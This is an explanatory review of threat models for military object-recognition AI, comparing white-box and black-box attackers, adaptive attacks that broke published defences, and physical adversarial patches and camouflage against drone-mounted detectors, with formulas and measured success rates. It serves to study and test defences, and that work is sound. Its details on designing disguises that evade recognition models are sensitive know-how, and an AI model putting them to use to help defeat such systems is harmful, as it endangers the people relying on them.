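# Should military AI be defended against an enemy who knows its design? White-box threat models and what adversaries learn in war

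## What do researchers and military practitioners disagree about?

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and label objects in camera footage, radar images and intercepted signals, because their sensors collect more than human analysts can look through. An enemy can deliberately cause these models to make mistakes, and how easily he can do so depends partly on what he knows about them. Researchers in machine-learning security usually design and test defences assuming that the attacker knows everything about them. Many practitioners, meaning the people who build, buy and assess military systems, however, think such an attacker is rare in war, where governments keep designs secret and an enemy seldom learns whether a trick worked.

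In a hypothetical case, a small drone with a camera patrols a supply road. An onboard model draws a box around each vehicle in the video and labels it a truck, car or tank. An operator behind the lines checks the boxes and decides what to do. The enemy commander who depends on the road wants the model to miss his trucks. He can send them under trees or in bad weather, as commanders have long done. He can also try to change the trucks' appearance to defeat this particular model, which is easier if he knows the model.

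The model is a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled example images instead of writing its rules by hand. Training sets the network's weights, a large collection of numbers that, together with its architecture (the layout of its layers), determine which label it gives any image. An evasion attack changes an object or signal so that a trained model misses or mislabels it. In *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues (2023) list four other kinds of attack: tampering with the training data, planting a hidden trigger, working out what data went into training, and copying the model. Copying matters for the trucks because an attacker with his own copy can take his time finding out what works best against the original. Their example of a defence model where copying would matter is one that helps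 a drone identify enemy positions.

The drone's model can be called secure only against a specified attacker. A threat model describes that attacker by what he wants, knows, can alter and can afford. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a security claim that leaves the attacker unspecified. Most of these details are easy to specify for the trucks. The commander wants the model to miss them, and might settle for having a truck labelled as a car. He can afford paint, netting and a few engineers. He can alter the outside of his own vehicles, but not the pixels inside the drone's camera.

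Academic researchers often assume that the attacker can alter the image itself, provided the alteration is small. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and D for a measure of the difference between them. The attack succeeds if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is some small limit, and the model mislabels x′. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of real threats, but defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues instead assume that a battlefield enemy has to work on physical objects, because an enemy who could already change pixels inside a military network could do far more destructive things there.

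### What the enemy knows, and what each attempt tells him

Researchers and practitioners disagree mostly about how much a threat model should assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the full model, which *Security-First AI* (2025) defines as its architecture, weights, training data and any preprocessing of the image. In war, this could be a commander who has recovered the weights from a crashed drone. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which public network the drone's makers started from, but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, only that something on board labels vehicles. He can still train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one he cannot inspect, and design a disguise that fools it. The disguise works only if it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real model.

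These labels leave out a good deal. Brink and colleagues add a fourth level, the "transparent box", for an attacker who also knows what protective measures the designers have taken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on published defences, drops the labels and lists what an attacker might have: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness the system uses in operation, and the ability to make queries. A query is one attempt on the target system whose result the attacker can observe. The study's minimum for a credible threat model is the architecture, the training algorithm and queries. A military designer may accept the first two but object to queries, because the drone's operators offer the commander no service where he could submit pictures of trucks.

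The term "black-box" tends to blur the difference between knowing a model's design and getting feedback from attempts against it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks on models that release explanations of their outputs, distinguish what an attacker knows of the model from what the deployed system returns. One experiment they review used a network that reads handwritten digits. Attackers needed 10 queries to build a copy with 95 per cent accuracy when each answer included the gradient (how the output would shift with each pixel), and 1,000 when each answer was only a label, though they knew equally little about the network's internals in both cases.

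An enemy who tries to fool a model in the field learns less from each attempt than he would from seeing the label the model assigned. If a commander sends a disguised truck down a supply road and nothing happens, the model may have missed it. But there may also have been no drone overhead, or the operator may have seen the truck and had nothing to fire, or let it through to find the depot. So an enemy can know a great deal about a design and still learn almost nothing from each attempt in the field. If he has the model's weights, though, he can run it himself and test as many disguises as he likes.

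### A rule from military telegraphy

The advice to assume an informed enemy came out of an argument among soldiers. In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in a French military journal that set out six requirements for the ciphers army commanders would send by telegraph. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant the secrecy of tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not of the key. His third requirement was that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Modern writers condense this into Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

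His reason was scale. A few people exchanging letters for a short while can get by with an ingenious private arrangement, he wrote, but too many people hold a method that serves a whole army indefinitely, and any engagement one of them takes part in could compromise it, even if every clerk is loyal. He even recommended a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

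Other military authorities thought Kerckhoffs asked too much of a cipher. They argued that orders in war matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that holds out that long is enough if the key is then changed. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that whoever solves one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He also thought it was a mistake to count on being able to change keys at will during a long campaign. Practitioners who expect to update a model faster than the enemy can exploit it are making a similar assumption.

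Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* restated the rule as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". This enemy knows every possible way of enciphering a message and how likely each key is, and lacks only the key in use. Shannon adopted the assumption partly to make the mathematics tractable, and he gave two answers to the objection that it was unrealistic. First, uncertainty about which system is in use can count as part of the key, so the assumption is less restrictive than it seems. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect that the enemy will eventually find the system out.

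Neither statement fits the drone exactly. A recognition model has no obvious key. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret if he can easily replace it after a leak and if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Weights meet neither condition well, because a new set takes data and training time, and an attacker who gets enough answers from a model can build something close to it. Shannon left out systems that conceal the existence of a message, which he thought mainly a psychological problem. The contest over the trucks is about whether one side notices an object at all, so his mathematics does not apply, though his advice about what to assume still might.

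### The two positions

Researchers hold that a fielded design must still be secure once the enemy knows it. Carlini and colleagues make the attacker's complete knowledge the guiding assumption of any threat model, and they think it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret. The assumption also makes testing efficient, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, whereas success against an ignorant attacker proves little about an informed one. This inference holds only if the white-box attack is competent. As *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) explains, some training methods only spoil the gradients that a particular attack relies on, and disguises built on a different model still fool the defended one. For the drone, the main worry is that secrecy will not last, because the enemy commander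 needs only one usable wreck and the designers cannot take back weights that he has copied.

Practitioners argue that even if secrets leak eventually, an enemy will rarely have the right model, at the right moment, with a practical way to exploit it, so other dangers deserve the money first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because they demand a lot of knowledge and the enemy often has cheaper ways to hide. They place real enemies somewhere between the white-box and black-box extremes. The case also rests on protected networks. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI components.

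*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that watch computer networks for intruders, makes the argument from scarce feedback most bluntly. It argues that real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that such systems are not set up for outsiders to query. But the same passage also says that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that require no knowledge of the model, which is a problem for anyone who relies on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues likewise found in computer tests that attackers without access to the model still did well, but they advise the department to protect its design details and training data anyway.

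Some of RAND's argument does not depend on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues designed patterns with complete knowledge of the recognition models, fixed printed copies to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone. On a computer, the patterns cut detection almost to nothing. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone climbed above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. This is decent evidence that distance limits even a fully informed enemy, though it comes from one vehicle and three models. It is weaker evidence about a weapon that flies right up to its target.

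An armed force must decide what its testers should assume about the enemy and what its commanders may rely on once the system is in use. Researchers and practitioners often argue as if these were one decision. Testers can give a mock enemy the model's weights to learn how the model fails, while the force keeps those weights secret from real enemies and gains whatever protection that brings. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) allows for this combination. Secrecy about how a system works may slow attackers down when added to good defences, and Kerckhoffs's warning applies to secrecy as the main protection.

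The remaining disagreement is over systems that fail the white-box test but that someone wants to field anyway. Failure is the normal result, since most published defences are soon shown to be wrong, according to Carlini and colleagues. A researcher will refuse to count secrecy towards a claim that the drone's model is secure. A practitioner can answer that a force which insists on beating an all-knowing enemy may end up with no recognition models at all, and that armies have used beatable equipment before. Zhang and colleagues recall the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices and success depended mostly on how quickly a side recognised the defeat, withdrew the device and issued a new one.

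### Weapons and surveillance systems

How much a military can rely on secrecy depends on the equipment, especially on where the model runs. Missiles and attack drones are sent at the enemy, and some fail to explode, so the enemy can recover whatever is on board, including the weights if the model runs there. If a surveillance aircraft only sends pictures home, its model can run in a building far from the front, and an enemy who captures the aircraft gets a camera and a radio link but not the model.

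The pace of updates also differs. Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks to work out a response to an attack, hours to send out new software and weeks to train people. Those figures suit a model on a central server. A missile in a sealed container may wait much longer for new software, and thousands of drones in the hands of front-line units will not all receive it on the same day. Noticing the attack may be the slowest step. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the time this takes is highly variable and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. When a model misses a truck, no log records the miss.

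Weapons also give the enemy more feedback than surveillance systems do. The enemy commander can count how often attack drones hit his trucks and how often they miss. Evidence about a surveillance system is late and ambiguous, if he gets any, because a strike two hours after a truck passes could have resulted from an informer's tip or a camera. The patrol drone over the supply road is an intermediate case. It reports silently, so he learns little from trying to get past it, but it carries its model on board, and one wreck in good condition would let him test his disguises against the model elsewhere.

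## Why do researchers assume the attacker knows everything?

Suppose the enemy commander never recovers a usable wreck, and the weights of the drone's model stay secret for the whole war. Researchers would still test the model as if he had them. One reason is the quantity they are trying to measure. Carlini and colleagues define a model's robustness by its worst case. For each image they take the most damaging change an attacker could make within the limit ε, and then they average the damage over many images:

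average over (x, y) of max L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over every image with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula has no term for what the attacker knows. That knowledge affects only how quickly somebody finds a change within the limit that fools the model, not whether one exists.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so testers run the strongest attack they have and report the damage. A weak attack misses changes that would have worked and makes the model look safer than it is. Random testing is even worse. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, but a tester who has the weights can use them to search for it.

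An attacker who knows a model's design can do anything an ignorant one can, so the model should never hold up better against the informed attacker. If test results show that it does, the tester probably ran the stronger attack badly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this pattern "hardness inversion". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes a case. One defence recoded the brightness of every pixel as a row of on-off values. Its inventors reported that the defended model kept 80 per cent accuracy under their white-box attack, but images altered to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed a better white-box attack that reduced it to 30 per cent.

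Full disclosure also lets other people check a claim. A white-box claim can be exact. For example, it can state that a model labels 90 per cent of a given set of images correctly when an attacker with full access to the model can change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone with the same files can try to refute it. A claim that relies on the attacker's ignorance is harder to refute, because a second tester who breaks the defence may have known more than the claim allowed. Carlini and colleagues urge inventors of defences to publish their code and trained weights, since even careful tests can contain subtle errors. They report that rebuilding the defences for the 2018 study took five times as long as testing them.

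### Defences that failed later

Most white-box attacks use the model's gradient to shift an image slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat, sometimes hundreds of times. A defence can defeat this procedure by making the gradient useless without fixing the model's mistakes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed security against a white-box attacker, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on giving the attacker bad gradients. Some included a step that has no gradient, such as rounding. Others changed each image at random, so the gradient varied, or ran the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient became extremely small or large. The researchers replaced the troublesome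 step with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the inventors had set for an attacker.

Both defences whose claims survived worked by training the model on attacked images until it labelled them correctly. The stronger one kept 47 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when each pixel could change by up to 0.031. An ordinary model scores 95 per cent on those photographs when nobody attacks it.

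Researchers concluded that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Most of the thirteen did not make models any more robust. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried.

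The table gives five examples from the two studies. They use different images and limits, so the rows do not compare with one another.

| What the defence does | Accuracy under attack, as its inventors reported | Accuracy under the later attack | Who attacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recodes each pixel's brightness as on-off values | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Resizes and pads each image at random | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
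| Cleans each image with a second network | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Combines several networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Combines networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Another of the thirteen defences shows what adapting an attack involves. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the model's scores for the possible labels shift abnormally, on the theory that altered images are less stable than ordinary ones. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that an altered image would pass if its scores matched those of an ordinary picture of something else, so they designed their attack to produce that match. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17 per cent of attacks, and none once they had also allowed for the noise.

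Another defence blends each incoming image with randomly chosen others. The model scored 63.4 per cent against an attacker unaware of the blending, about 57 per cent against the inventors' own adaptive attack, and 43.9 per cent against the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Without the blending, it scored 42.5 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent protection depended on the attacker's ignorance or lack of skill.

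Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, so the fact that they broke all of them is better evidence about the range of ideas that had failed than about the failure rate. It is also a reason not to trust white-box tests too much, because nearly all the inventors had run adaptive attacks, but they often reused ones designed for older defences or stopped them after too few steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of these attacks, because each defence needs its own. A military that gives a mock enemy the model's weights therefore still needs people on that team who know how to use them to attack it.

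Work on language models has since followed a similar course. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests the defences of Google's Gemini with attacks designed around them, explicitly to avoid security through obscurity. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks also got past recent defences for language models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) judged that a decade of research on evasion attacks had produced no remedy beyond additional training, which still looks right in 2026. A designer should expect that a skilled attacker with a recognition model's weights can make it fail on a substantial share of images, even after robust training, which has drawbacks of its own.

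### Does a recognition model have a key?

Researchers also assume full knowledge because a leak of a model's weights is permanent. An army can keep using a cipher machine after the enemy learns how it works, because it can change the key within hours. But an enemy who copies a model's weights keeps the copy, and the army may never find out. A white-box test is stricter than Kerckhoffs's principle, though, because it doesn't let the defender keep even a key secret. Several researchers have therefore looked for some part of a model that could serve as the key.

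The weights are the obvious candidate for a secret key, but even a newly trained set may not shut out an attacker who has the old one. Carlini and colleagues note that an image designed to fool one model will often fool another with a different architecture and different training data. But Tramèr and colleagues write that two networks trained from different random starting points can differ a good deal inside, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An army would still reject a new cipher key if the old one opened a third of its messages, though a commander might be content with a disguise that hid a third of his trucks. Drones of one type also tend to carry the same weights, so a single wreck exposes them all.

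A second idea is to scramble each image with a secret key before it reaches the model. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, modelled their scheme on Kerckhoffs's second requirement. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the model's output for any image, but lacks the key. They do not address the white-box case. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the scrambling method is public and only the key is secret, but changing the key means retraining the model, which takes far longer than resetting a cipher machine. The scheme also assumes that the attacker never sees an output produced with the correct key. This is a strong assumption for a drone, which must carry the key to process every frame. An enemy who recovers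 the drone may also recover the key. Zhang and colleagues at RAND also tested scrambled inputs, along with models kept in reserve.

An attacker may be able to work out such a secret without capturing it. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that monitors a secretly chosen subset of the network's internal values, and acknowledges that an attacker could discover the choice by feeding in various inputs. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the network itself, but anyone with access to one protected system can watch its inputs and outputs and construct images that fool it. The paper claims that those images will not fool a system with a different key. If so, an army could give each batch of drones its own key and limit what an enemy learns from one wreck. But the claim comes from the scheme's own designers, and they made it the year before Tramèr and colleagues showed how often such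 claims fail.

Randomness looks more promising, because it leaves no fixed secret to steal. A drone could carry several models and pick one at random for each frame. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, provided the attacker knows how the system draws it. But the attacker doesn't need to predict the draw if he can find a change to the image that works for nearly every possible draw. The inventors of the resizing-and-padding defence in the table had called an attack over a larger set of random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack's average effect across the random patterns and brought accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. That strict count matters because a drone films each truck in many frames, and a randomised defence has a new chance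 to work in each one.

The evidence on choosing a whole model at random is less direct, because these studies tested groups of models that vote or pool their scores. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining weak defences gave little more protection than using each one alone. A disguise that fools most of the voting models will also fool a randomly chosen one most of the time. An enemy who captured a drone would also have every model in the pool.

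### Objections to the assumption

A recognition model has no workable key, so a white-box test is a stricter standard than the one Kerckhoffs set for ciphers, and critics have asked whether it is sensible. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and let him change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make such small changes and could not find one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

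This complaint is mostly about what the attacker may alter, but it also matters for what he knows, because a defence proven against an attacker with full knowledge holds against less informed attackers only if they can change no more than he could. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence then available for reading handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limits on changes to the image, and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. They used no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data, and the model made a mistake after a median of six tries. An enemy commander need not keep the changes to his trucks small either, so a model that passes the standard white-box test might still miss a truck under a tarpaulin.

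Gilmer and colleagues are more moderate about what the attacker knows. They endorse older advice that designers should count on keeping very little secret, but should also work out what a realistic enemy could know, since assuming an all-knowing one may be too pessimistic. For example, a social media site might ban a user the first time he tries to upload a forbidden picture, so they write that it may be reasonable to assume an attacker there can make only a limited number of queries. The two sides overlap, since Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the guide by Carlini and colleagues.

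In *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, a talk at Stony Brook University, Kevin Eykholt asked whether protecting against white-box attacks is futile. Eykholt, a researcher at IBM, had earlier designed stickers that made models misread road signs. He argued that white-box defences usually fail against black-box attackers, because they hide a model's mistakes without reducing them, and that testers should therefore concentrate on black-box attacks. Studies of broken defences support his claim about why these defences fail. His advice to testers follows less easily, because a defence that fails against an ignorant attacker also fails against an informed one, so its inventors must have run the white-box test badly. Tramèr and colleagues already advise testers to include black-box methods when gradients are unreliable.

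A 2024 paper by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues is more persuasive, because they consider how an attacker would get his knowledge. They examine a published attack on a model that flags improper access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a nurse or doctor with white-box access to the model and at least part of the access log. One week's log holds about 82,500 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day without a day off would know of 140 requests, and would have to infer more than 24,000 others to reach the 30 per cent that the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumes. Eykholt and colleagues add that if an outsider had white-box access, this would indicate a larger security failure than a fooled model. The argument is good for a model on a guarded server but much weaker for a drone, because the enemy could recover the model from a crashed one.

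They also complain that reviewers dismiss any defence that falls short of near perfection, and a test that every defence fails cannot rank them. Part of this problem comes from grading defences as pass or fail. Testers can rank defences against a fully informed attacker if they report how much accuracy survives. On the same photographs and with the same limit, attacks by Athalye and colleagues left one defence at 47 per cent and others at 9, 5 or zero. One of Tramèr's thirteen, a defence for speech recognition, raised the change needed to fool the system from 41 units to 46 on a scale of 65,536, a small but measurable gain. White-box scores cannot rank defences that all score zero, however. A force choosing between two of those would want to know which is harder to beat for an enemy who knows only part of the design, and it would need a different test to find out. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020),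 which compared nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, treated it as an open question whether defences that informed attackers had broken could still stop weaker ones.

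## How much does each piece of knowledge help an attacker?

An enemy who knows only part of a design can guess the rest, and several groups of researchers have measured what the guessing costs him. An attacker with the weights works from the model's gradient, and the simplest way to use it is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

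As before, L is the loss of the model f and ε is the limit, here on the change to any one pixel. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each brightness value in the image, the rate at which the loss would grow if that value rose slightly. The attacker uses only the sign of each number, raising the brightness by ε where it is positive and lowering it by ε where it is negative. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 100 becomes 108 or 92.

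Each change is hard to see, but they all increase the loss. An image 32 pixels square has 3,072 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If every change adds a thousandth to the loss, together they add about three. With the usual loss function, this lowers the model's confidence in the right label from near certainty to about 5 per cent.

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute its gradient, because he does so by running the network's arithmetic backwards from the answer to the image. Without the weights, he can compute the gradient on a surrogate network and hope that the altered image also fools the target. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which concerns self-driving cars, describes how he can improve his odds by designing one pattern against several different surrogates at once. If the target gave him answers,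 he could instead work from repeated queries, without a surrogate.

### RAND's five attackers

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much an attacker loses with each missing piece of knowledge. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 73 per cent of ordinary images correctly. They then attacked it using the fast gradient sign method, with five different levels of knowledge. An attacker who lacked the weights had to train a surrogate network, and if he didn't know the architecture, the researchers had him guess it wrong.

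| What the attacker knew | What he had to supply | Accuracy the model lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | Nothing | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | His own training run | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | Training data | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | A guess at the architecture | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | Training data and a guess at the architecture | 55 points | 18% |

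The attacker who knew nothing did 55 points of damage, about 85 per cent of the white-box attacker's 65. Knowing the architecture added 3 points, knowing the training data added 2, and knowing both added 8. Knowing the weights as well added only another 2. When Zhang and colleagues heavily blurred the ignorant attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, his damage fell by just 2 points.

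These figures only weakly support their advice to protect weights and training data first, and they call the advantage an enemy gains from such details minor. The architecture may simply be harder to hide, because researchers tend to use similar networks for the same job. An enemy who hears of an image-recognition system can guess the general type of network.

The experiment is too simple to show what a real system should keep secret. All five attackers pushed the model's accuracy close to or below 10 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing among ten labels. Extra knowledge can make little difference when an attack is this strong, and the study does not state how large ε was. It also gives only one result for each attacker, so gaps of 1 to 3 points might change or vanish if the networks were retrained.

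Zhang and colleagues suspect that the ignorant attacker did well partly because the photographs in CIFAR-10 are so alike that his surrogate came out close to the original. His guess about the network may also have been only slightly wrong. They describe his error as assuming 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but elsewhere they say the network has three layers, so perhaps he was wrong only about the layers' width. A white-box attacker would also normally take many small steps rather than one, which would probably widen his lead over the ignorant attacker. RAND's result also seems at odds with the success rate that Tramèr and colleagues give for the best transfer attacks, which is typically under half.

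RAND also tried two defences on the same network. One was to keep spare models in reserve. Zhang and colleagues split the training images into three parts and trained a separate model on each, so that a force could replace a model whose weights had leaked. The thief could then use the stolen model only as a surrogate for attacking its replacement. But a model trained on a third of the images is weaker. Under the black-box attack, these models kept 10 to 12 per cent accuracy, against 18 per cent for one model trained on all the images. That single model kept 8 per cent if the enemy had its weights. On these figures, keeping spares gains 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy if a theft occurs and loses 6 to 8 if none does. It is therefore better only when the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 per cent, even assuming the force notices the theft at once.

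The other defence was to scramble each image before the model saw it, for example by shuffling its pixels. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the network, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 per cent. Networks of this type look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens once an enemy learns the shuffle.

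### A surrogate for the wrong sensor

Missing knowledge cost the attacker far more in a test on military vehicles by three researchers at TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used public video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, driving in circles at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the camera. The footage came in three kinds: visible light, infrared by day and infrared by night. For each kind they trained a separate copy of YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and then designed a faint pattern to lay over every frame so that the detector would report nothing. Their attack repeats the gradient step many times:

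x′ₜ₊₁ = Π[x′ₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(x′ₜ, ∅))]

Here ∅ means "no objects", α is the size of each step, t counts the steps, and Π trims any change larger than ε, which was 8 on the scale of 255. The sign in front of the step is now a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss for one particular wrong answer. Van Lier and colleagues designed each pattern on two vehicles and tested it on the other seven. The table gives the percentage by which each pattern reduced mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly.

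| Pattern designed for | Visible-light detector | Daytime infrared detector | Night infrared detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 75% | 7% | 2% |
| Daytime infrared | 29% | 97% | 39% |
| Night infrared | 18% | 42% | 87% |

All three detectors shared an architecture and a training recipe, so an attacker who used a pattern made for the wrong detector still knew a good deal about his target. He lacked the right weights and the right kind of images, and his pattern did less than half the damage of a matched one in every pairing. His task was also harder than that of RAND's attackers, because he needed one pattern that worked on every frame, while they could compute a fresh change for each photograph. Random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1 per cent, so the pattern's exact form mattered. An enemy who recovers the model for a drone's colour camera may therefore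 learn little about fooling the thermal camera beside it.

The vehicles' distance mattered much less. A pattern designed only on infrared footage from 1.5 kilometres reduced the score by an average of 89 per cent at the other ranges. But these figures describe a digital attack, in which the enemy must gain access to the camera or its video feed. Van Lier and colleagues consider such a break-in unlikely on a well-protected military system, though severe if it happened, and note that operators could become suspicious if every vehicle vanished from the screen.

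The poor transfer between sensors supports Zhang and colleagues' advice to compare several kinds of sensor. They also warn against simply letting the sensors vote. By their reading of the crash report, two of the three sensor systems on an Uber test car failed to recognise a pedestrian whom the car killed in Arizona in 2018.

### Getting the disguise in front of the camera

An enemy who prints or paints a pattern cannot choose the distance or angle from which a drone films it. In RAND's flights with the Jeep, even full knowledge of the detectors stopped helping above about 100 feet, although Zhang and colleagues had used only printable colours and designed one pattern to work at different scales. Even at 100 feet, their published frames show the detectors splitting the Jeep into two objects rather than missing it, so an operator would still have looked at the right spot. For surveillance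 aircraft filming from much farther away, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too large for a moving truck to carry.

The height at which a pattern fails depends on the camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much of a roof decal's detail gets through:

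ρ = R · g / s

Here s is the decal's width in metres, R is the number of pattern cells across that width, and g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. ρ is the number of cells that blur together in one pixel. Their decal is 2 metres wide with 256 cells across. When a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, about seven cells blur into each pixel, and the whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide. If the drone doubles its height with the same lens, the decal must be twice as wide to fill as many pixels, whatever its designer knows about the model.

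Shrestha and colleagues had white-box access to two models and tested the decal in simulation. Against one model, looking almost straight down, it succeeded on 69 per cent of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres and on 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Full knowledge helped very little against the other, a detector called RetinaNet, where the decal hid about 5 per cent of vehicles and an ordinary decal of the same size hid about 3 per cent. They also printed decals for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed 21 pairs of scenes, with and without the decal, at equivalent heights. The decal never succeeded, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. The simulated rate was 12 per cent, so they do not claim that printing weakened the decal.

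Real cars gave the attacker better results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector and filmed three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). A 1.2 by 0.8 metre poster on the roof cut the detector's confidence to 20 to 34 per cent of normal from the lower height and 21 to 75 per cent from the higher one. RAND's 100 feet is therefore not a general limit. But the detector misses a car only if its confidence falls below the threshold for reporting a vehicle, and the study does not report how often that happened outdoors.

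Woo and Lee also found that the disguise that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors. In simulation, strips laid on the ground around the car cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the roof poster. Outdoors, the strips left 43 per cent of the detector's confidence in one test and 75 per cent in another, much worse than the poster did from the same height. Woo and Lee attribute this to small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint, which upset the alignment between car and strips, while a poster moves with the car. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model could also choose the wrong disguise if he never tested his options outdoors.

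Painting the whole vehicle may avoid part of the problem of size. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares four earlier full-vehicle designs in simulation, and the best cut a detector's average score from 90 to 32 out of 100. The score fell to zero when the camera was 45 degrees or more above the vehicle, but it was still 65 at ground level, partly because the uncovered tyres are strong cues.

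Infrared cameras create other difficulties for the attacker. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), heat blurs the sharp edges that these patterns need and drifts in ways the attacker can't control. The paper also reports that many infrared attacks transfer poorly between architectures. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tests infrared patches worn by pedestrians but includes only people more than 120 pixels tall, so its results are weak evidence about attacks on a distant truck.

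### One detection every 3.3 seconds

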